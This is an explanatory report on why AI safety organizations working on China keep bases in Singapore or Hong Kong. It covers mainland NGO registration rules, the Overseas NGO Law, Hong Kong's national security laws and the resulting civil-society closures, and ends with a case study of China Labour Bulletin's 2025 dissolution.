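# Singapore and Hong Kong as offshore bases for AI safety organizations that work on China

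## The organizations and what an offshore base means

Several small organizations that work on AI risk in China keep an office, a legal entity or a regular meeting place in Singapore or Hong Kong. Their field, frontier AI safety, deals with severe risks from the most capable AI systems, such as misuse for weapons or the loss of human control. Chinese and American companies build most of those systems, so people who worry about the risks want researchers on both sides to talk to each other. The "mainland" usually means the People's Republic of China without Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. An offshore base is an office, legal entity or regular place of work outside the mainland that is used for work concerning the mainland.

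Some of the organizations have Chinese founders, like Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, has a Singapore office, and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Others are foreign groups that seek out Chinese researchers, like the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a nonprofit that convenes Chinese and Western scientists. There are also regional groups that recruit locally, like AI Safety Hong Kong, a volunteer group that runs reading groups and webinars. Some people at its events come from Shenzhen, the mainland city across the border.

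The Hong Kong group overstated the gap when it claimed, in a 2026 funding application, that people who work on AI safety elsewhere have "almost no connection" to their counterparts in China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, document contacts that include Chinese participation in the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. They also describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 to represent China in international talks on AI risk. Its members are universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed research centers and institutes under the industry ministry. Small independent nonprofits are rare in the mainland's AI safety community, partly because of the rules on nonprofits.

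### Four meanings of "based in"

"Based in Singapore" can refer to an organization's legal registration, its staff, its bank account and funders, or the place where it meets people. A single group could have a Singapore company, researchers in Beijing, a grant from California and a yearly workshop in Hong Kong, each subject to different rules.

Where an organization registers determines which government supervises it and which courts hear its disputes. In both Singapore and Hong Kong, nonprofits usually register as companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders. Instead, the members promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails with debts. The company can sign contracts, employ people and hold a bank account in its own name, and it normally spends any surplus on its stated purpose.

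Where an organization's staff work can matter more than where it is registered. A person who works in Beijing for a Singapore company is subject to mainland law, as is any mainland colleague who helps, and registering the company abroad does not change that.

A project without a legal entity can use fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity receives and administers grants on the project's behalf. The charity may be in a country where the project has no staff. How the money gets from the donor to the people who do the work varies from case to case.

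A meeting place needs only rooms and visas, not registration or staff. Many of the meetings in this field are Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. When some officials take part, diplomats call it Track 1.5. The distinction is unclear for China, since many of the experts work for state bodies. Singer and colleagues mention, for example, that a center under the industry ministry has joined Track 2 dialogues on the digital economy.

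When AI Safety Hong Kong applied for funding, it was a Hong Kong organization in two of the four senses. Its volunteers and monthly reading groups were in Hong Kong, its webinars drew people from many countries, its volunteers funded it themselves, and it had not yet incorporated. Concordia AI has an office in Singapore but held its July 2026 forum on frontier AI safety in Shanghai.

### Why independent groups struggle to register in the mainland

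Nonprofits in China can register as membership associations, service organizations or foundations. About 878,700 were registered at the end of 2024, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). The government created many of the associations and foundations or keeps close ties with them.

The main hurdle for an independent group has been the "dual management system", which required it to find a ministry or provincial agency willing to supervise it before it could apply to the civil affairs authorities. An agency gains little by agreeing and takes on responsibility for whatever the group does. ICNL reports that supervisors were hardest to find for groups without government connections in sensitive fields such as advocacy, labor and legal aid. AI safety is not on that list, and a group that runs technical workshops would probably have an easier time than a labor rights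 group. A small team with foreign donors and views on how the state should regulate AI would have more difficulty.

Local governments have relaxed the sponsor requirement for some types of organization over the past 15 years. A 2018 national draft would have let science and technology associations, among others, register without a sponsor, and an AI safety group would most plausibly fit that category. The draft never became law, and ICNL notes that the Ministry of Civil Affairs has left it off its yearly legislative plans since 2024.

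According to ICNL, a membership association must also have at least 50 individual or 30 institutional members, a fixed location, qualified staff, and assets of 100,000 yuan if it is national or 30,000 yuan if it is local. For a team of six people, the membership rule is a bigger obstacle than the asset requirement. The government revised the regulation on 12 March 2026, so these thresholds may have changed.

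Many groups avoided all this by registering as ordinary companies, which need no supervising agency, or by not registering at all. For a long time the authorities mostly tolerated them. *Cultivate Aridity and Deprive them of Air*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, quotes a Chinese scholar who summarized the old policy as "no recognition, no banning, no intervention". The authorities have since become less tolerant. In March 2021 the Ministry of Civil Affairs and other bodies told companies, media, internet platforms and financial institutions not to associate with unregistered groups.

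A group can operate legally as a company, but it loses access to foreign grants. According to ICNL, registering as a nonprofit became the only way to get foreign funding once the Overseas NGO Law was in place. This is a serious problem for an AI safety group whose likely donors are foreign foundations.

### The Overseas NGO Law

Before 2017, foreign nonprofits in the mainland worked in a grey area, and many of them also registered as businesses. Only 29 had a registered representative office in 2015, according to *What is the Foreign NGO Law*, a guide from ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society. The Overseas NGO Law ended the grey area on 1 January 2017. The legislative record in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the principal drafter. The ministry also administers the law.

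An overseas nonprofit can act in mainland China either by opening a representative office or by filing a temporary activity, according to the *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2018), the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's official English translation of the 2016 law.

| | Representative office | Temporary activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to agree | An official sponsor from a published list, then the police | A Chinese partner, which obtains any approvals and files the papers with the police |
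| Main condition | More than two years of substantive work outside the mainland | The partner must be a state organ, people's organization, public institution or social organization |
| Timing | Police decide within 60 days of the application | Filing 15 days before the start |
| Duration | Long-term, with a yearly plan and a yearly report | Up to one year, then a new filing |
| Money | Through the office's own bank account, on record with the police | Through the partner's bank account, with separate accounting |

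An organization that has neither registered an office in the mainland nor filed for temporary activities may not carry out activities there. Article 9 also forbids it to pay or commission anyone else to do so on its behalf. ICNL's *FAQ* on the law counts funding, events and projects as activities. A Singapore nonprofit with no office or filing would therefore violate Article 9 if it paid a researcher in Beijing to run its project there.

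Under Article 46, the police can confiscate money, issue warnings and, in serious cases, detain the people directly responsible for up to ten days. Mainland organizations and individuals who knowingly cooperate with an unregistered group, or take its money, face the same penalties. A careless foreign funder therefore puts its Chinese colleagues at greater risk than itself.

The list of permitted partners does not include companies. On the wording of Article 16, a foreign nonprofit therefore cannot file a temporary activity with a company as its partner, which excludes most of the mainland's leading AI developers. A university can be the partner, since Chinese law treats universities as public institutions.

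Universities have a second advantage. Under Article 53, separate state regulations govern exchanges between overseas and mainland schools, academic organizations and institutes for natural science or engineering. A professor at a foreign university can therefore work with Tsinghua under different rules from those that apply to a ten-person nonprofit. This partly explains why so much contact in the field goes through universities.

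Opening a representative office remains uncommon. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a briefing by an American law firm, counts 728 offices as of March 2026, compared with the more than 7,000 foreign nonprofits that early reports expected the law to affect. The firm's lawyers see the sponsor as the chief obstacle. The law gives little detail on a sponsor's duties or deadlines, and officials worry about being held liable for a foreign organization's conduct. A young organization cannot apply until it has worked abroad for two years.

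Shanghai may offer an easier path. Since January 2026, the authorities of the Lin-gang Special Area, part of the city's free trade zone, have been allowed to sponsor overseas technology organizations themselves. They also offer subsidies and easier access to the international internet for research. Morgan Lewis recommends the area to technology groups. It is unclear whether the authorities there would welcome a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, as opposed to an industry association. If they would, the case for an office in Singapore or Hong Kong would weaken.

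### Hong Kong bodies count as "overseas"

The law covers Hong Kong organizations without naming the city, because Article 1 defines its subject as nongovernmental organizations "from outside China's mainland". The Chinese term translated as "overseas" is *jingwai* (境外), literally "outside the borders". ChinaFile's *Are NGOs in Taiwan, Hong Kong, and Macau Subject to This Law?* (2017) confirms that the term includes all three places for legal and regulatory purposes.

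China Development Brief's *Hong Kong NGOs Registering in Mainland China* examined the police's public register for the first five months of the law. Hong Kong groups held 25 of the 90 representative offices and accounted for 55 of the 84 temporary activities, 25 of which were filed by Oxfam's Hong Kong branch. They would not have gone through the procedure if a Hong Kong address exempted them from it. Most were charities in poverty relief, education and social services, many with decades of mainland work behind them, so their success is weak evidence of how an AI policy group would fare.

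A Hong Kong nonprofit thus has the same standing under this law as one from Singapore or San Francisco. In Hong Kong or Singapore, an organization can exist without a mainland sponsor, receive foreign grants and hire people. To run a project in Beijing or pay someone there, it still needs one of the two routes in the table or a channel the law does not cover, such as a university exchange.

Holding an event outside the mainland may not exempt it from the law either. ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) mentions reports from the years after 2016 that some police bureaus applied the law to activities abroad when a foreign organization funded or worked with participating Chinese nonprofits. ICNL could not establish how widespread this was. An invitation to a workshop in Singapore is probably safe for most academics, but an organization that sponsors a mainland nonprofit's trip cannot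 be certain that the police won't apply the law to it.

### Two separate legal systems

Hong Kong has been a special administrative region of China since Britain handed it over in 1997. The Basic Law, the region's constitutional document, leaves it its own courts, common law, currency and company register, so a nonprofit can incorporate there under local rules. Under Article 18, a national law applies in the city only if it is listed in an annex to the Basic Law. Beijing's legislature can add to that annex after consulting a committee and the Hong Kong government, but it does not need their consent. It used this power for the national security law on 30 June 2020, according to *2020 年全國性法律公布* (2020), the Hong Kong government notice that brought the law into force. Article 22, reproduced in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's background paper *立法會秘書處擬備的背景資料簡介* (2009), requires mainland departments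 to get the city's consent before they set up offices there and to obey its laws. Article 23, however, as quoted in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *《維護國家安全條例》*, requires the city to legislate against offences such as treason and subversion and to bar local political bodies from ties with foreign ones. Hong Kong's separation from the mainland is real in company law and banking but weaker in politics, where the British government sees continuing damage to the city's autonomy, according to the FCDO's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026).

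Singapore is a sovereign state, so Beijing cannot add to its laws as it can to Hong Kong's through Annex III of the Basic Law. A Singapore company limited by guarantee answers to Singapore's regulators and courts, and mainland police have no powers there. This is the clearest legal difference from Hong Kong for a nonprofit that fears a sudden change in the rules. Singapore is farther from the mainland, however, so its reading groups cannot draw people from Shenzhen for an evening as Hong Kong's can. Singapore's independence also protects the company more than the people around it. A Chinese citizen on its staff has to go home at some point, and any mainland office, partner or bank account stays under mainland law.

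## The 2020 national security law and Hong Kong's civil society

Before 2020, nonprofits used Hong Kong for mainland work in two ways. Charities such as Oxfam's Hong Kong branch ran projects inside the mainland and, from 2017, filed them with the mainland police. Rights groups reported on the mainland from Hong Kong. *Anatomy of a Crackdown* (Chow, Kellogg and Lai, 2024), a study for the Georgetown Center for Asian Law, mentions Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which both kept offices and research staff in the city for many years, and a local group that supported mainland human rights lawyers.

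Before 2020, Hong Kong law allowed groups to form, recruit members, seek money at home and abroad, and criticize officials in public. Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing bans, regularly got permission to march. From 1990 the Hong Kong Alliance held a vigil every 4 June for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and it campaigned all year for democracy in the mainland. Colonial-era laws on societies and public order still limited these freedoms. Beijing's policy hardened after the street occupations of 2014. In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland set off enormous protests, in which police arrested more than 10,000 people. Beijing responded with the national security law in 2020.

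### The four offences

The law covers secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. *The Law of the People’s Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020) is an official English translation from the Hong Kong government.

Secession, under Article 20, means working, with or without force, to separate Hong Kong or any other part of China from the country, or to change its legal status by unlawful means. Subversion, under Article 22, requires force, the threat of force or "other unlawful means", a phrase broad enough that prosecutors could charge 47 opposition figures who had organized or stood in an unofficial primary election. Terrorism, under Article 24, covers grave violence or sabotage for political ends, including sabotage of the electronic systems that run public services.

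Under the national security law, ringleaders in secession or subversion face ten years to life in prison. Giving money for someone else's secession or subversion is a separate offence under Articles 21 and 23, with a sentence of up to ten years.

### Collusion

Article 29 contains two offences. One concerns information: a person may not steal, buy or unlawfully hand over state secrets, or intelligence about national security, for anyone outside the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. The other concerns foreign requests and support. A person commits it by asking a foreign government, organization or individual to carry out one of the acts below, by conspiring with them to do so, or by taking their instructions, funding or other support in order to do so:

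- waging war on China, or using or threatening force to seriously undermine its sovereignty
- seriously disrupting how the Hong Kong or central government makes and carries out laws and policies, where serious consequences are likely
- rigging or undermining a Hong Kong election, where serious consequences are likely
- imposing sanctions or a blockade on Hong Kong or China, or engaging in "other hostile activities" against them
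- using unlawful means to provoke hatred of either government among Hong Kong residents, where serious consequences are likely

The sentence is three to ten years in prison, or ten years to life in grave cases. The foreign party is guilty of the same offence.

Under this wording, accepting a foreign grant is a crime only when the money supports a listed act. Using a Californian foundation's grant to run a reading group is far from any listed act, but using it to lobby for sanctions is clearly one of them. Using foreign money to publish criticism of government policy is harder to classify, because the law does not define "serious disruption" or "hostile activities."

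Beijing has the final say on what those terms mean. NPC Observer's *Legislation Summary* (2020) notes that Article 65 gives the power of interpretation only to the standing committee of Beijing's legislature, and gives judges no guidance on how to interpret undefined terms. In November 2022, Hong Kong's top court allowed a British barrister to defend Jimmy Lai, the publisher of the newspaper *Apple Daily*. The Hong Kong government refused to let the barrister in for the case, and the committee then used its power to issue an interpretation that in effect overruled the court.

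Collusion cases are few. Chow and colleagues counted 38 arrests, and charges against nine people and three companies, by the end of 2023. The best-known case is Lai's. Hivos, a Dutch development organization, reports in its EU-funded *Enabling Environment Snapshot* (2026) that a court convicted him in December 2025 of conspiracy to collude and conspiracy to publish seditious material. In February 2026 he received 20 years, the heaviest sentence under the law so far. Lai ran a large newspaper that opposed Beijing, so his case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a small research nonprofit.

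### What the authorities can do to an organization

An organization that commits an offence under the law must pay a fine, and under Article 31 the authorities then suspend its operation or revoke its registration. Article 32 allows them to confiscate any money used or intended for the offence.

Article 43 allows police, before any trial, to search premises and devices, take a suspect's travel documents, freeze property connected with an offence, and order people to delete what they have published. With the Chief Executive's approval, they can also intercept communications. Hivos reports that since March 2026, anyone who refuses to give police a password in a national security investigation risks up to a year in prison. A nonprofit that keeps confidential notes of conversations with mainland researchers would have to take this into account even if it had never been a suspect.

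Article 42 of the law bars bail unless the judge has sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant will not continue to endanger national security. Defendants can therefore spend years in jail before a verdict. Three leaders of the Hong Kong Alliance went into custody in September 2021, and their trial opened in January 2026. The Chief Executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, and the Secretary for Justice can replace the jury with a panel of three judges. The law guarantees the presumption of innocence and a lawyer, and trials in Hong Kong's own courts are normally open.

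The national security law covers more of what an organization does if it is set up in Hong Kong. Under Article 37, the law applies to such an organization wherever in the world it acts. It applies to a Singapore company only for offences committed in Hong Kong or with consequences there and, under Article 38, for offences against Hong Kong committed from abroad. Hong Kong police pursue people overseas. In July 2025 they added 19 people associated with an overseas "Hong Kong Parliament" to their wanted list.

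Article 54 requires Beijing's security office in the city, the foreign ministry's office and the Hong Kong government to "strengthen the management of and services for" foreign nonprofits. Unlike the mainland's Overseas NGO Law, it creates no register or sponsorship requirement, but it gives officials a mandate to build such a system later.

Article 55 departs most clearly from the separation between Hong Kong's legal system and the mainland's. With the central government's approval, Beijing's security office can take over a case if foreign involvement makes it too complex for Hong Kong, if the Hong Kong government cannot enforce the law effectively, or if there is a major and imminent threat. Mainland prosecutors and a mainland court then handle the case under mainland criminal procedure. In *Nat’l security subsidiary laws in effect* (2025), the government described these as a very small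 number of serious cases and announced rules requiring everyone to comply with legal instruments the office issues in them. The foreign involvement condition is a concern for groups whose purpose is contact between China and foreigners.

### The 2024 Ordinance

Hong Kong's own Safeguarding National Security Ordinance followed in March 2024. Three parts of it matter most to a nonprofit with foreign partners.

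The offence of external interference carries up to 14 years in prison. A person commits it by working with an "external force" through improper means, with intent to influence, for example, how the central or Hong Kong government makes policy. Taking an external force's money counts as working with it. Improper means include a material misrepresentation, certain threats and any criminal offence. External forces include foreign governments and parties, foreign organizations that pursue political ends, and international organizations. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Safeguarding National Security Bill* (2024) counts any body that two or more countries, regions or places establish by treaty as an international organization. The requirement of improper means protects open, honest policy work, but a foreign foundation that funds advocacy could still count as an external force if its work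 is treated as pursuing "political ends".

The Ordinance's definition of state secrets includes secrets about the technological development or scientific technology of China or Hong Kong, which could cover work on advanced AI. It also includes secrets about major policy decisions and economic and social development. Information qualifies only if its unauthorized disclosure would be likely to endanger national security. The Hong Kong government explains in its pamphlet on the Ordinance that it wrote the definition with reference to national laws, and that the Ordinance adds offences of unlawfully acquiring, possessing and disclosing such secrets. A researcher in Hong Kong who receives an unpublished document from a mainland laboratory therefore has to consider whether it contains state secrets, a question that before 2024 arose mostly under mainland law.

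The Ordinance also allows the Secretary for Security to ban an organization from operating in the city, without any prior court conviction, if he reasonably believes the ban is necessary for national security. Hivos adds that the authorities can remove both companies limited by guarantee and registered societies from the register on national security grounds, so the choice of legal form gives little protection.

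The government keeps adding national security rules. *New security regulation now in effect* (2026) announced a regulation dated 9 June 2026 that took effect the same day. According to the South China Morning Post, a case that the Chief Executive certifies becomes a national security case even if the act took place before the 2020 law existed. The regulation does not change Article 39 of that law, which limits its offences to acts committed after it took effect, but it extends the procedures to older cases, including stricter bail and no one-third reduction of sentence for good conduct.

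### Counting the closures

The most cited figure comes from Chow and colleagues, who documented the closure of 90 nonprofits and, separately, 22 media organizations. They included a group only if public sources or first-hand information clearly tied its closure to the crackdown. Their study period runs to the end of 2023, although one passage gives 90 as the total on 1 October 2022. They report that closures slowed from mid-2022, which may be why the number hardly changed.

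The figure of 175 trade unions often cited alongside the count of 90 comes from the Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor, an exile group in Britain, and covers every union that has left the register since the law took effect. Chow and colleagues could link only 31 of those closures to the crackdown, and their 90 already includes them. Hivos cites "over 90 NGOs and 175 unions" as separate figures, but without the overlap the total is about 234, and some of the remaining unions probably closed for ordinary reasons. Activists founded 489 unions in 2019 and 2020, many as part of the protest movement, and 47 of the 63 unions that dissolved in 2021 dated from those years. Ordinary closures cannot explain all the departures, though, since only seven unions left the register between 2018 and 2020.

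Among other counts, the news site Hong Kong Free Press lists over 60 groups and Human Rights Watch nearly 100. The choice of which groups to include can produce a gap that large. The Georgetown figure falls to 59 without the unions and rises to 112 with the media organizations. Counts also depend on their cutoff date and on how much proof of motive the compiler requires. Chow and colleagues think the true number is well above theirs, because a group that closes out of fear has good reason not to say so.

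Closures have continued, though it is harder to attribute all of them to the law. Hivos lists the Democratic Party, which disbanded in December 2025 after more than 30 years, and the Hong Kong Federation of Students, which announced its end in February 2026 after 68 years. It also lists Radio Free Asia's Cantonese service, which stopped after American funding cuts, and a harbour protection society that closed after the government amended the harbour law. In August 2025 the government moved to strike around 300 societies from the register, only six of which were identifiable democracy or localist groups, so counting every deregistration as political would greatly overstate the number of political closures.

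Arrest figures are firmer because they come from the government. Hivos reports 385 arrests for national security offences by the end of 2025 and at least 174 convictions. Chow and colleagues give 286 arrests two years earlier, 40 percent of them for what they class as speech crimes. They wrote in early 2024 that the government had never lost a national security case. That stopped being true later that year, when the court acquitted two of the 47 politicians in the primary election case and convicted the other 45.

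### How groups came to close

Prosecutors charged only a few of the groups that closed. Most shut down under pressure without a trial, and Chow and colleagues describe a common sequence. State-owned newspapers, usually *Wen Wei Po* or *Ta Kung Pao*, published several hostile articles about a group within days or weeks. Officials then repeated the accusations, and police asked about money and foreign contacts. If the group still had not closed, raids and charges could follow.

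Wall-fare, a group that wrote letters to prisoners and brought them toiletries and snacks, announced on 14 September 2021 that it was closing, six days after the Secretary for Security suggested that gifts such as hair clips and M&Ms threatened national security. Other groups met intermediaries who claimed to carry messages from the authorities. One veteran activist recalled being warned that his organization would get the "*Apple Daily* approach" of arrests, raids and frozen assets unless it disbanded.

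This evidence comes from 27 interviews about 26 organizations. The researchers looked for people from groups that had disbanded or suffered badly, found more through those contacts, and kept everyone anonymous. Most of the interviewees they met in person had already left Hong Kong. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the pressure worked on its targets, but weak evidence of how many nonprofits came under pressure.

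Foreign organizations also became cautious. Several said they had closed their Hong Kong offices or barred staff from traveling there on business. Many avoided contact with local partners because they could not tell whether joint work was safe, and some local activists turned down meetings with foreign consulates.

### Money

Before 2020, many of Hong Kong's rights groups applied for grants from donors in the United States, Europe and Australia, because local funders found their work too sensitive and mainland donors could hardly fund it. Others chose to rely on their members instead of foreign money. After 2020, pro-Beijing newspapers attacked groups for grants they had received years earlier. The founder of one human rights organization told Chow and colleagues that the group could find no secure way to accept foreign money and could not pay its staff without it. Local donations also shrank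 because many private donors emigrated.

Trade unions are the only nonprofits for which Hivos reports a formal restriction on foreign grants. Since 5 January 2026, a union has needed the registrar's approval before accepting foreign money, with penalties of up to HK$200,000. Hivos's phrase "strict foreign funding bans" overstates this approval requirement, which applies only to unions. Other nonprofits can still accept foreign grants without approval, but no official will confirm in advance that a particular grant is safe.

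Organizations have also lost access to banking. In June 2021 the Secretary for Security froze HK$18 million belonging to three *Apple Daily* companies, and the newspaper printed its last issue a week later. A bank can do similar damage by closing an organization's accounts. The League of Social Democrats, a small opposition party, lost its accounts in 2023 and dissolved in June 2025. A former senior member of another group told Chow and colleagues that in 2021 a government department withheld the final payment for a project and the group found its accounts frozen.

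Raising money from the public has become difficult. The Hong Kong Journalists Association had to move its fundraising online after venues cancelled its events, sometimes at the last minute. Online fundraising may become harder too, because in December 2022 the government proposed requiring official approval for many crowdfunding campaigns.

The Inland Revenue Department also decides which groups count as charities. Charities pay no tax on most of their income, and their donors can deduct their gifts. Since 2021 the department's guide for charities has included a warning that a group will lose this status if it supports or takes part in activities contrary to national security. Hivos reports tax audits of eight independent news outlets, several bookshops, and some of their staff and relatives, and many people in the city saw these audits as political. The Social Welfare Department, a major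 funder of services, can similarly end its agreement with any organization that breaks national security law.

### The government's defence

Officials reply that the laws affect few people, and 385 arrests are few for a city of more than seven million. But that figure excludes everyone who, without being arrested, closed an organization, deleted old posts or left the city, which are the effects the Georgetown interviews describe.

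The Hong Kong government also argues that other countries have similar laws. The Security Bureau's reference page, *Safeguarding National Security Ordinance*, lists British statutes from the Treason Act of 1351 to the National Security Act of 2023, along with American and Australian ones. Brand Hong Kong (2024), a government publicity office, calls the 2024 Ordinance a constitutional duty and a practical need, and maintains that it protects residents' legitimate rights. The comparison is fair for some offences, such as espionage. It is weaker for the 2020 law, which a body outside the local courts can interpret and which allows for trial in another legal system. Foreign security laws do not normally have these features.

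*Hong Kong*, a white paper from China's State Council, traces the struggle over the city's security back to the Opium War of 1840. Beijing released it on 10 February 2026, one day after Lai was sentenced (lcbackerblog, 2026).

Hong Kong's tax register still lists thousands of charities, so the loss of 90 groups barely changes the total. That total includes schools, churches and hospitals, whose survival is no evidence about groups that criticize policy or work with foreigners on political questions. Unions allow a rougher but more useful test. If 489 new unions amounted to a 56 percent increase, as Chow and colleagues report, the city had about 1,360 unions at the peak, and the 175 that left the union register were about 13 percent of them.

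Officials also say they have not rejected a protest application since 2022. In April 2023 the organizer of a May Day march disappeared for four hours, then cancelled the event and said the national security law prevented him from explaining why. A record of approved and rejected applications would not include his march.

### Which groups closed and which carried on

The law most affected groups whose main work was politics. According to Chow and colleagues, the crackdown eliminated almost all of the human rights and pro-democracy groups and most of the independent labor organizations. Professional associations, student unions, religious groups and a few humanitarian funds also closed, often because of some connection with the 2019 protests. Several Hong Kong-based groups that worked on mainland China have closed too, including China Labour Bulletin, which monitored mainland labor disputes.

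Hivos reports that welfare groups continue to function as long as they provide services and stay out of politics. In 2024, activists still saw some room for work on women's rights, the environment, labor conditions and sexual minorities, provided that it stayed informal and polite. That room has since narrowed. Chow and colleagues listed the League of Social Democrats among the surviving groups, but it had disbanded 15 months later. Hong Kong Unison, which supported ethnic minorities, closed in 2025. Hivos attributes the closure to the political climate, while the group said it had completed its mission.

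The authorities do not close every group they dislike. The Journalists Association is still open, despite public accusations from the Secretary for Security and two arrests of its chairman. Technical and academic bodies hardly appear in either study, probably because they had less trouble, though neither set of researchers looked for them.

Some groups moved abroad. A former board member of one told Chow and colleagues that the people it served became more willing to make contact after the move because they thought the risk was lower. But an activist who had left said she could no longer "feel the pulse on the ground".

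## China Labour Bulletin and other China-focused groups that closed or left Hong Kong

Of the groups that closed, China Labour Bulletin (CLB) was probably the closest in structure to an AI safety nonprofit. It was a Hong Kong company with a small staff and foreign grants, and it published research on mainland China. It announced its dissolution on 12 June 2025, the same day the Hong Kong government announced a collusion investigation into an unnamed organization. Nobody has shown publicly that the organization was CLB.

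### Three decades of work on mainland labor

Han Dongfang, a railway worker, founded an independent workers' federation in Beijing during the 1989 Tiananmen protests and spent 22 months in prison, where he caught tuberculosis. He went to the United States for treatment, could not return to Beijing, and arrived in Hong Kong in 1993, according to AsiaNews' *China Labour, the voice of workers' protests in China, closes down* (2025).

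Han started CLB the next year as a monthly newsletter in Chinese and English. The Chinese edition at first imitated the look of official newspapers, according to *China Labour Bulletin*, a profile on Devex, a website for development workers. In 1998 Han began a program on the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, where he talked to mainland workers about their disputes. CLB then found mainland lawyers for some of them. By 2005 CLB had far more cases than it could take on, so it turned to teaching workers to bargain collectively with their employers. That work gained ground after several hundred workers at a Citizen Watch factory in Shenzhen went on strike in 2011 and demanded negotiations. CLB grew quickly in the early 2010s, until the crackdown on mainland civil society that began in 2014 made the work harder for it and its partners.

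CLB also kept a database of strikes, protests and workplace accidents, which it published as online maps. In International Viewpoint's *China's labour movement under fire*, a scholar who had compiled an earlier strike dataset called the map the best resource for the decade after his data ended. The China Dissent Monitor, a protest database run by the American organization Freedom House, also drew on CLB's records, according to The Strategist. Mainland censors blocked CLB's website, according to Minjian Danganguan, an online archive of Chinese civil society, so the site's readers were mostly journalists and academics elsewhere.

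CLB was open about its funding. Its website listed government and quasi-government bodies, trade unions and private foundations as donors, "all of which are based outside of China" (quoted in Kern, 2025, *What happened to China Labour Bulletin?*). Some grants paid for particular projects and others for running costs. CLB worked from Hong Kong for almost five years after the national security law took effect.

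### Five years under the new law

Other Hong Kong groups that worked on mainland issues closed earlier. In August 2021 police wrote to the China Human Rights Lawyers Concern Group to demand information under the national security rules. The Standard's *China Human Rights Lawyers Concern Group announces disbandment* reports that the group replied and then decided in September to disband. The Hong Kong Alliance, which organized the Tiananmen vigils, received the same demand and refused it. Police arrested its leaders, the authorities froze its assets, and its members voted to dissolve it. In March 2025 Hong Kong's top court quashed the convictions for refusing the demand, because police could lawfully make it only to a "foreign agent" and prosecutors had not proved that the Alliance was one.

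Han stayed and narrowed his work. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Labor Rights Group Led by Former Tiananmen Protest Leader Closes* (2025), he had told his staff in recent years to focus on disputes at foreign companies, which are subject to foreign laws. He told the newspaper in 2024 that he was certain the mainland's state security and the local national security police were watching his offices, adding, "I prefer to be open rather than to hide." Academics had warned that CLB could become a target because a US-registered charity funded part of its work.

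Kern, who has documented Hong Kong's protest movement, describes CLB as pragmatic. It cooperated with the mainland's official trade union, the only legal one, and he knew of no time the authorities had called it "anti-China". He was surprised that it had survived so long, but could not identify anything it had done recently to provoke the authorities.

### From 12 to 14 June 2025

On 13 May, a month before the closure, the Hong Kong government introduced rules on cases handled by Beijing's security office in the city. Anyone who knows or suspects that the office is investigating a case may not disclose information about it without a reasonable excuse or lawful authority. CLB gave up its office in Cheung Sha Wan at about the same time. But some three weeks before the closure, Han marked his work anniversary on LinkedIn and urged his team to "continue our important work", according to an Associated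 Press report in Newsday.

On 12 June 2025, national security police searched the homes of six people and the office of one organization in Kwai Chung. They took bank documents and devices, served court notices requiring the people involved to surrender their travel documents, and arranged interviews for Beijing's security office. The government announced the operation that night. According to the Hong Kong government's *Joint operation by Office for Safeguarding National Security* (2025), the six people and the organization were suspected of collusion between November 2020 and June 2024.

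CLB posted its notice the same day. In a few lines, it attributed the closure to "financial difficulties and debt issues" but gave no figures. Reports differ on the timing. Kern puts the notice early on 12 June, while AsiaNews puts it in the evening. The New York Times reported that the raids took place hours before the notice, and Radio Free Asia's *China labor rights group shuts down in latest setback for civil society* reported that CLB announced its closure shortly after the investigation began. None gives an exact time. If Kern is right, CLB may have decided to close before the searches, whereas an evening notice would fit a decision made under pressure that day.

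The website still worked on Thursday, but Kern saw it go down at around 10:30 on Friday morning. The group's social media pages were gone by then. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that an Agence France-Presse reporter visited the Cheung Sha Wan office that afternoon and found it closed, with the sign removed. Security staff said the landlord had taken the office back at least a month earlier. Han spoke only to Taiwan's Central News Agency, saying that he had made the decision himself for financial reasons and would remain in Hong Kong. He declined to answer other questions.

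Also on Friday, China Daily (2025), a state-owned newspaper, reported that police had arrested six people. But the next day, in a radio interview covered in RTHK's *No arrests made from joint collusion probe* (2025), Secretary for Security Chris Tang said that police had arrested nobody and that the people interviewed might be suspects, witnesses or people with information. He also said that Beijing's office had not invoked Article 55, which would have let it take over the case, and that it had asked the police for help partly to find out whether the case met the conditions for invoking the article.

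### Was CLB the target?

The strongest evidence that CLB was the Hong Kong organization suspected of collusion is that it closed abruptly on the day police searched that organization's office. CLB also had foreign donors. Kern wonders whether Beijing's office took part because the case had some connection with the mainland, which would also fit CLB.

The main evidence against this is the address, since Cheung Sha Wan is not in Kwai Chung. But CLB had left its old office a month earlier, and Kern had heard that it might have opened another, perhaps in the Kwai Chung area. This is hearsay, though a new office would explain both the empty office and Han's post about carrying on.

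The financial explanation is plausible too. The US government cut many of its foreign grants in early 2025, and a group that depended on overseas donors could have run short of money and given up its office to save rent. Debts and an investigation could both have played a part, because donors and banks tend to avoid organizations under police investigation. Han's own account does not settle the matter, because if CLB was the target, the rules of 13 May would have made it risky for him to say so.

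It seems more likely than not that the unnamed organization was CLB, but this is an inference. Many accounts omit this uncertainty. AsiaNews wrote the next day that the closure had much more to do with the security law than with money. It also claimed that new regulations had made foreign grants for this kind of work a threat to national security. That claim goes further than the collusion article does. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, later wrote that CLB "was shut down".

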